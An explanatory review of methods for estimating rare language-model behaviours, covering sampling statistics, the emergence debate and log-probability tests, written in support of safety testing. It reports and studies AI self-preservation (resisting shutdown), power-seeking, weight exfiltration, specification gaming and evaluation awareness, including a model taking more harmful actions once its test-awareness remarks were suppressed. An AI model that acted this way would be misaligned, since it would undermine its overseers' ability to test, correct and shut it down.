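# Measuring rare self-referential and power-seeking behaviors in language models

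## Rare behaviors and the limits of ordinary testing

Some AI safety research estimates how often language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce rare responses, preferably before the models are released to the public. Such a response might appear perhaps once in a thousand or once in a billion times. Developers usually check a model by sending it a set of test inputs and looking for bad responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of such a set at hundreds to thousands of inputs, while models in public use process billions a day. A behavior can therefore be missing from every test and still occur daily among users.

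### From scores to a response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support system has read "refund order please" and has four candidate tokens for its next step. The model first computes a raw score for each: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

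Under greedy decoding, the system always takes the most probable token, so it looks up the order every time and a tester never sees a denial. Under sampling, the usual practice in chatbots, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities and denies the request about once in 52 runs. The system also divides the scores by a temperature setting before the softmax step. With the same model and the same input, the probability of a denial is about 0.001 at temperature 0.5 and 0.079 at temperature 2.0. A rate of misbehavior therefore describes a model at particular settings.

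The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. These products get very small, so researchers use their logarithm, the log-probability, which they can get from the model for any given string without sampling. But a behavior can usually be expressed in many different strings. A model can object to a shutdown in countless wordings, and Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the sequences that count as objections.

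Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore use the elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled response to a fixed query shows the behavior in question. A query is one input, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text). A person, a classifier or another model judges whether each response shows the behavior. The elicitation probability ranges from 0 to 1, but a single response shows only whether the behavior occurred that time. A harmless response to a query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 looks the same as one to a query with a probability of zero, and Jones and colleagues found many queries of the first kind. The average of these probabilities over a stated set of queries is the behavior rate, the share of responses that show the behavior.

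Each sampled token matters more in agents, which are models that use tools and act in several steps. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token can lead to a different tool call, whose result affects everything the agent does afterwards.

### Talk of itself and reaching for power

Self-referential behavior covers a model's statements or reasoning about itself, its training or its present circumstances. Much of the recent work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "This appears to be a test" in its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces before its answer. The paper separates recognizing a test from saying so, and both from acting on it. Counting such remarks in transcripts measures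 only how often models say they recognize a test. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, such remarks appeared at an extremely low rate, and its authors think it likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without writing it down.

These remarks matter because a model's behavior may change with them. The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress remarks about being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to elicit them.

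Power-seeking behavior covers acquiring resources or access beyond what a task needs, avoiding shutdown, and copying oneself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues tested for three kinds: actions that increase the model's power, actions that keep it from going offline (self-preservation), and actions that send its weights, the numbers that make up the model, or other important information outside (self-exfiltration). In one mild example from Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the study, a model with a role in, say, sales or medicine must say whether it would rather "create new policies" or "analyze the existing policies". The first answer counts as power-seeking because the model would begin to shape the organization it works for. Jones and colleagues warn that a preference on a multiple-choice question might not carry over to how the model behaves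 when it can act freely.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can assign staff to tasks optimally but keeps making worse assignments because of an age or gender bias. More capability generally helps, but a propensity can do harm when it is either too strong or too weak. For example, a system with too little risk aversion may choose badly because it is reckless, and one with too much because it is paralyzed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted models' task performance better by using measures of both capability and propensity than by using either alone.

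Capability and propensity need different evidence. One confirmed case of a model copying its weights to an outside server proves that it can, however many runs came before. Estimating how often it would do so also requires knowing the number of runs and the situations they covered. A clean record is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the ability, or have it and hardly ever use it. If it lacks the ability, an improved version may still show the behavior. A behavior rate also means very little without the set of queries used to measure it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to summarizing a propensity as one average because that average shifts with the mix of situations in the test.

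### Zero hits in n trials

If a behavior has probability p in each response, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the rate when testers find no cases. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three." For example, 3,000 responses with no cases are still compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

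The rule comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators call for the rule when a suspected side effect did not occur in trials.

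Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests. Zero harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, leaves an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Zero in 2,100, the size of the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined, leaves 0.14%. The same arithmetic gives the chance that a model with a known rate passes without a single hit:

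| True rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Each test has a detection floor, the lowest rate of a behavior that it can reliably distinguish from zero. For a direct count over n samples, the floor is about 3/n, the rate at which the chance of seeing the behavior at least once reaches 95%.

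A clean result is still evidence, but its strength depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with a given harm rate and one with half that rate, and asks how far 520 clean responses should move someone who began at even odds. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. With 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to about 43%, and with 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it hardly changes. Even with 100,000 trials, Kaur calculates, a clean run cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The rates are assumptions and Kaur claims no new mathematics, but neither is needed to conclude that good tests for common harms provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

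The bound also depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet. The trials must be independent, but test writers tend to write prompts in families of paraphrases. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 responses carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. Kaur treats this correction as a rule of thumb and prefers to model the clustering itself. The judge must also detect the behavior when it occurs, and a judge that misses half of all cases doubles the bound.

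It is also not always clear what counts as a trial. In the model card released with Claude 2, Anthropic reported four flagged cases among 328 prompts. The developers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted flagged prompts rather than flagged responses. Kaur derives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. The card doesn't include enough information to calculate the share of responses that fail, which is the rate users would encounter.

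A clean result also applies only to queries like those in the test, unless we make some further assumption. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, and real attacks may look more like the test prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

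### The price of a number

Putting a figure on a rate costs far more than detecting it. If testers sample n responses and count the hits, they can expect np hits, with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is the second divided by the first:

relative error ≈ 1/√(np), and so n ≈ 1/(p × error²)

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive this formula for engineers who study failures of bridges, buildings and aircraft. A hundred occurrences of the rare event give an error of about 10%, however many harmless responses are sampled along with them. For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes 10 million samples, whereas about 300,000 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The 10% is one standard deviation, so the estimate will be off by more than that about one time in three. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical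 Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives a more demanding example, in which estimating a rate of one in a million to within 1% takes 10 billion samples.

Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of direct counting does not depend on the shape of the event, however irregular. For language models, this means a count is equally accurate whether a behavior comes in one wording or ten thousand, provided the judge recognizes them all. Faster methods give up some of this robustness. Importance sampling, for example, draws from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the alteration. Beck and Zuev warn that a badly chosen distribution yields a very poor estimate.

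Whether such small rates matter depends on how much a model is used. A behavior that occurs once in a million queries would occur about 1,000 times in a billion, yet a test of 3,000 responses would miss it 99.7% of the time. Those 1,000 events might come from a tiny risk in every query, or from one query in a million that triggers the behavior every time. In the second case, a developer could find the query and fix the problem. A test that draws one response per query cannot distinguish these cases, which is one reason Jones and colleagues estimate a probability for each query.

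### More queries, or a different model

One way a previously unseen behavior can appear is through more queries to the same model. If each response has the same probability p of showing the behavior, the chance of at least one case in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises smoothly from nearly zero to nearly one as n grows, even though the model does not change. When Jones and colleagues write of predicting the "emergence" of power-seeking actions, they mean the first appearance of an action as queries to one model accumulate, which they forecast from much smaller tests.

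In the second case, the test stays fixed and the model changes, because developers train it further, make it larger or replace it with a successor. This changes p itself, and the first curve can't be used to predict how. For example, a model could have a rate of one in a million and its successor a rate of one in a hundred. Each would have a smooth curve over queries, but the rate would differ between them by a factor of 10,000. Even an exactly correct forecast for a billion queries to today's model therefore doesn't predict the behavior of next year's model.

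On the second axis, researchers disagree about emergence in its more usual sense, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability or behavior as models grow or train. On some tasks, models of increasing size scored close to zero until a larger one did well. Some researchers conclude that the larger model does something the smaller ones did not do at all, and that the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. Others hold that the probability of success had been rising all along, and that a threshold metric, which counts only full success, hid the rise. For safety, it matters whether dangerous behavior has a measurable precursor that rises early enough to act on. Ordinary tests cannot settle this. Suppose a behavior's rate grows tenfold with each new model, from one in a million in the first to one in a hundred in the fifth. On the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), that is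 close to a straight line, with a step of about 2.3 each time. Yet a test of 1,000 responses would most likely show nothing for the first three models, perhaps one case for the fourth and about ten for the fifth. The results could be the same if the behavior were truly absent from the first three. Telling the two possibilities apart requires measuring rates in the early models that are too low for an ordinary test to detect.

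## When a finer metric turns a jump into a slope

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that harsh scoring had made gradual progress look like a jump.

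### Fifty correct tokens

Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^50:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens per answer | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.0014% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
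| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |

Suppose the rows are four models of increasing size, each tested on 100 questions. The smallest will almost certainly score zero, and the next has about a 60% chance of scoring zero. The two largest will get about 8 and 61 answers right. On a chart, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. The smallest model had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of answering each question correctly, but 100 questions are far too few to reveal it.

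Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had a reason to expect steady progress per token. Researchers have found that a model's loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of its size, a regularity they call a scaling law. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a smoothly falling loss means a smoothly rising q:

q(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α < 0

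accuracy on whole answers ≈ q(N)^L

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), c is a constant and L is the length of the answer. The exponent L makes the curve steeper as answers get longer. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. If a model's errors cluster in the same answers, for example, it will get more answers entirely right than the formula predicts. Still, the formula produced curves similar in shape to the published jumps.

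### The same outputs under different scores

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one must change to reach the correct answer, the improvement became smooth. They also scored exact answers on a larger set of questions. All four models performed above chance, so the smaller models' true accuracy had never been zero.

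They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks on which other researchers had marked apparent cases of emergence. More than 92% of these cases appeared under two threshold metrics. One gives a point only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. On tasks where the performance of Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump under the second metric, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities for the options. The team also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

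This is good evidence about the jumps that researchers had reported by 2023, but changing the metric also changes what is being measured. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that a smooth substitute can't explain the sudden rise in the score that people care about. The same problem applies to dangerous actions. An agent that gets 45 of the 50 tokens in a harmful command right will usually have done no harm, and we can't infer from a steady fall in its wrong tokens how often it will get all 50 right.

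### Sampling until an answer passes

Hu and colleagues therefore kept the strict score and measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

1. Take one test question and sample answers from the model one at a time, checking each as it arrives.
2. Stop when r answers have passed, and record the total number of answers, K. If that takes more than 10,000 or 100,000 answers, depending on the task, stop anyway.
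3. Estimate the pass probability as r/K, and average the estimates over all the questions.
4. Repeat this for several model sizes, fit a curve and extend it to a larger model.

A question that a model passes once in 40,000 attempts gets a small positive score instead of a zero. The resolution is infinite only in theory, because the number of attempts is capped. If no answer passes in 100,000 attempts, the pass probability could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three.

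Hu and colleagues sample because a programming problem has many correct solutions, and a log-probability covers only one of them. For the curve in step 4, they assume that the loss on each correct token falls as a power of model size, and that it falls at the same speed for every token. The pass probability P should then follow exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are now positive constants. Taking logarithms twice gives

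log(−log P) = log c − α log N

which is a straight line in log N. A bend in the line means that the task departs from ordinary scaling.

To save computing time, they set r as low as 1 or 2, which makes single estimates very noisy. If r is 1 and the true probability is small, the estimate 1/K is within a factor of two of the truth only 47% of the time and more than ten times too high nearly 10% of the time. With r = 2, these figures are 64% and just under 2%. Averaging over many questions reduces the random error but not the upward bias, which arises because an early pass raises the average more than a late one lowers it. For a true probability of 1 in 1,000, 1/K averages about 7 in 1,000 and 2/K about 2 in 1,000. When r is at least 2, the formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

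For one group of tasks, Hu and colleagues estimate the standard error of each score by repeatedly resampling the task's 20 questions. This captures random error but not the upward bias. They prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed count most probable, but such estimates can be biased. The bias is proportionally largest for the smallest probabilities when r is 1, so it could make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. It may not affect all of their results, because drawing a fixed number of samples avoids it. They seem to have done this at least some of the time, since the pass rates they report for two programming problems are all multiples of 1 in 1,600.

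### A forecast for a larger model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted their curves to the models of up to 1.5 billion and predicted the pass rate of the largest. Their tests included HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic checks, and two BIG-Bench tasks, reasoning about dates and guessing films from emojis. They made each forecast in two ways, with one curve for the average score and with separate curves for individual questions:

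| Task and model series | Measured pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (9% too high) | 0.05987 (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (21% too high) | 0.04402 (3% too high) |
| Dates, series 2 | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (9% too high) | 0.00352 (2% too high) |
| Films, series 2 | 0.00261 | 0.00238 (9% too low) | 0.00311 (19% too high) |

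The 0.05% error in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the eight. Separate curves help because pass rates on different questions improve at different speeds. On one easy programming problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the one with 1.5 billion parameters. On a hard one, it was zero for the three smallest models and reached only 0.8%. For problems with too few passes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues also used the model's loss on the reference solution.

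Most of these forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a short way. The largest model is only 1.6 times the size of the next one, and it solved just 6% of the programming problems per attempt. The study therefore supports measuring very low pass rates and extrapolating from them, but it includes no successful forecast of a rise from nearly zero to reliable success.

False positives can also easily distort such low rates. In the film task, models of every size sometimes passed by accident when the title was an everyday word such as "It", so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses would cause the same problem in a count of rare misbehavior.

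Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, progress accelerated with model size even under the fine metric, so a straight line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the large ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the curve.

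One popular explanation for sudden abilities is that hard tasks require several steps to all succeed. Hu and colleagues prove that this would instead make improvement slow down as models grow, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits performance on the whole task. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. This idea matches their curves, but they fitted it after the fact and call their own check superficial. Whatever the explanation, forecasts based on the measurable precursors of these five tasks would still have been too low.

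### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that some thresholds are real. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and compared them by pre-training loss (the average loss per token during initial training) instead of by size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of 12 test sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two versions of a set of math word problems. On these, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

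Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, to check whether the threshold was an artifact of scoring. The threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they show that it can improve without the model knowing any more about the questions. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, though it knows no more than the first. They think the same problem affects the LaMDA result, where by their calculation only the largest model did better than guessing. That calculation depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had scaled the scores.

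This is a serious reply because the threshold remained after the change of metric that should have removed it. But Du and colleagues found a point where improvement begins, not a jump to high performance. They also didn't apply continuous metrics to the math problems, and the value of 2.2 holds only for their training text and tokenizer. PassUntil can't settle the question for multiple-choice exams, because Hu and colleagues designed it for tasks on which guessing scores zero. With four options, lucky guesses can hide a small model's slight progress.

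### Probability on the wrong options

Even when the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly, the score may be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this with five model families and 12 multiple-choice tests. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. But most multiple-choice scores compare only the listed options, whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. After this rescaling, only 40% of the questions still had such a strong correlation. Counting only whether the correct option came first weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead didn't restore it, so even a continuous metric can be hard to predict.

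The probability a model gives the correct option isn't enough to predict its multiple-choice accuracy, which also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it divides the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. For any given probability of the correct option, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probability on wrong options could vary by many orders of magnitude. This variation doesn't cancel out over many questions, because it affects the score only when a wrong option's probability comes close to that of the correct one.

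Their finding is consistent with Du and colleagues' objection to the smooth curves. The probabilities a model assigns to the correct and incorrect options can rise together, so a rising probability for the correct answer doesn't prove that the model is learning to choose it. The same caution applies to tests that make a model choose between a harmless and a power-seeking answer.

### Chance in training

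Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. But two models of the same size can differ even if they learn from the same data, because a number called the random seed determines each model's starting weights and usually the order in which it sees the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

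As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with only one model per size is likely to see this switch and mistake it for a threshold. Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Runs still split into successful and failed groups when a continuous score based on the model's loss replaced exact answers, so strict scoring alone did not create the split.

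Zhao and colleagues then tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training large models from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they randomized the final layers 80 times and continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently scored around chance or better at 10%. Much of the split came from the answer format, because a model that fails to name a valid option scores zero. Randomizing a few layers is also only a substitute for full training runs.

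In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked such jumps during training. They used Pythia, a public family of models with copies saved throughout training, and studied ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a time that varied from seed to seed. The copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it.

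Baherwani and colleagues also identified a mechanism for the jump, which coincided with a change in attention, the part of the model that determines how strongly each earlier token affects the next. When they copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the model saved just before it, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance.

This is the best evidence against smooth precursors, since the jump occurs in the probability itself. But the models are tiny by today's standards and the tasks are simple. The main results also use a single prompt per task, although Baherwani and colleagues report that the findings hold with more prompts. And a probability described as "very small" could have risen from one in a million to one in a thousand before the jump, which would be a useful warning. To check this, researchers would have to plot the probability on a logarithmic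 scale at closely spaced points in training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds some support for real jumps. It reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

The chance that a training run succeeds is different from an elicitation probability. If 30% of training runs produce a skill, a developer who trains one model will get one that either has the skill or mostly lacks it, not one that shows it in 30% of its responses. A smooth curve averaged over many runs is therefore little help in predicting a single expensive run.

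### Where the dispute stands

The evidence partly supports each of the original positions. Many of the early jumps came from harsh scoring and small tests. But some abilities appear abruptly in individual training runs even under continuous metrics, although the chance that a run acquires them can change gradually with model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a claim of emergence stronger if it survives a change of metric, prompt and subset of questions, and if a mechanism explains it. Subsets matter because averaging over easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold. By this standard, Baherwani and colleagues have a stronger case than Du and colleagues, who tested other metrics but identified no mechanism.

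Researchers also disagree about how well they can predict performance on tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) accepts that changing the metric sometimes removes emergence, but describes the abilities that remain as "stubbornly emergent", a phrase from Zhao and colleagues. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) considers reliable prediction an open problem even with carefully constructed metrics. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic and treats performance as a predictable function of a few observable quantities. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions. Those conditions don't hold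 when a developer changes the data, the design and the later training stages between two models.

### From skills to propensities

For rare misbehavior, all of this evidence is indirect. The argument of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo starts from a smoothly falling loss on the correct tokens, so it depends on training making the correct answer more likely. That generally holds for skills, which usually have a correct answer, but a propensity has no correct answer that training must favor, and developers can train it up or down. After pre-training, they use methods such as instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and preference optimization, which trains it toward responses that people prefer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that these methods can change performance substantially without additional pre-training. They could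 also reduce a model's resistance to shutdown while its skills keep improving, or increase it by accident. A curve through five earlier models would then be of little use for predicting how strongly the sixth resists shutdown.

The evidence on skills applies more directly to misbehavior that requires a skill, such as copying weights to another server. That skill, like any other, may improve smoothly or appear suddenly. Researchers still have to measure the propensity to misbehave, either by using the log-probabilities of a model's answers about itself or by comparing models across sizes and training stages.

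PassUntil could help with some of these measurements. Hu and colleagues sampled until a model solved a programming problem, but they point out that "pass" can mean any criterion, including a score from another model. A tester could therefore sample until a model resists a shutdown request, and repeat the test on each new version. The straight-line formula would not apply here, because it assumes that the loss on the target answer keeps falling as models grow.

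## Reading self-referential and power-seeking answers from log-probabilities

The way to measure a propensity that takes the least compute is to ask a question with a few fixed answers and read the probability the model gives to each. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) contains a simple test in which a small model reads an invented shutdown scenario and must choose between KEEP and STOP. The probabilities of the two words show how close the choice was.

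### From two options to one score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the question so that each answer is a single token, such as A for avoiding shutdown and B for accepting it, and stop the input where the answer would begin.
2. Read the log-probabilities of A and B.
3. Normalize by dividing each option's probability by the sum of the two.
4. Report the log-odds of A.

With two options, the last two steps reduce to a subtraction:

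log-odds of A = log P(A) − log P(B)

The softmax function divides both options by the same sum, so at temperature 1 the log-odds are just the difference between the two raw scores. Suppose four successive models answer the same shutdown question:

| Model | Log-odds of "avoid shutdown" | Probability | Expected cases in 100 samples | Top-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.2 | accept |
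| 2 | −4 | 2% | 2 | accept |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 12 | accept |
| 4 | 0.5 | 62% | 62 | avoid |

A tester who records only the top-ranked answer sees three models accept shutdown and the fourth avoid it, but misses that the log-odds of avoiding shutdown rose by a similar amount each time. A straight line through the first three models would have predicted log-odds of 0, an even chance, for the fourth, which would have been a useful warning though not an exact forecast. The tester must also state the temperature, because it divides the log-odds. At a temperature of 0.5, the first model's log-odds of −6 become −12, a probability of about 6 in a million.

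Normalization can mislead if the model rarely gives either answer. A model might answer A 0.01% of the time and B 0.03%, and otherwise almost always decline to choose. Its normalized score for A would be 25%, even though it almost never picks A. Testers should therefore report the options' total probability before normalization. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) reports this total for eight open models asked to rate their own states from 0 to 9. The ten digits together received 99.9% of the probability on average and at least 72% in every answer.

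The same scoring works with more than two options. In a game from *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but picking 3 also leads to a shutdown, whose length the prompt gives on a scale from 0 to 10. If a model tends to avoid shutdown, the probability of 3 should fall as the length rises, and log-odds would show even a slight fall.

### Early results from questionnaires

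For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write the test questions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* summarizes their findings that larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

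Both trends describe how a rate changes between models, and the shutdown trend shows that preference training can strengthen a tendency developers would not want. But a larger model might talk more about preserving its goals simply because it is better at producing what people expect an AI to say. In its own test, the Qwen3.5 study likewise counts KEEP as a response that resembles self-preservation but denies that it demonstrates such an objective or motive. The 2022 results also come from models several generations old.

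### Detecting an injected concept

Replies to a shutdown question can't be checked against a correct answer. Experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, allow such a check because the researcher changes something inside the model and then asks about it. Lindsey (2025) introduced the best-known version at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, adds it to the model's activity during a conversation, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. After an injection of "poetry", the model guessed in one reply that the thought concerned "language itself, or perhaps poetry". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, with almost no false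 positives.

These rates come from sampled answers, which can miss weak signals. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for such signals in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking the question. They then started the model's reply with "The answer is" and read the probability of "yes" as the next token, averaged over nine concepts:

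| Text before the question | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the experiment only | 0.2% | 0.3% | about 0.4 |
| The same, plus a document arguing that AI models can introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% | about 4.4 |

In the first row, the model's most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection. Counting sampled answers would require roughly 39,000 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.2% from 0.3% at the usual 5% significance level. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that reading the probabilities is several orders of magnitude more efficient.

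The small shift in the first row is weak evidence by itself. The percentages are rounded, so the true change in log-odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.85. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also injected concepts before unrelated questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and report only that the answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. The 0.1-point shift on the introspection question is within that range. The second row is much stronger evidence, although injection also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points.

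They found a clearer signal inside the model using the logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then dropped sharply in the final two or three. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports the same pattern in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even in trials where these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value. Injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is "no", so a general push toward "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

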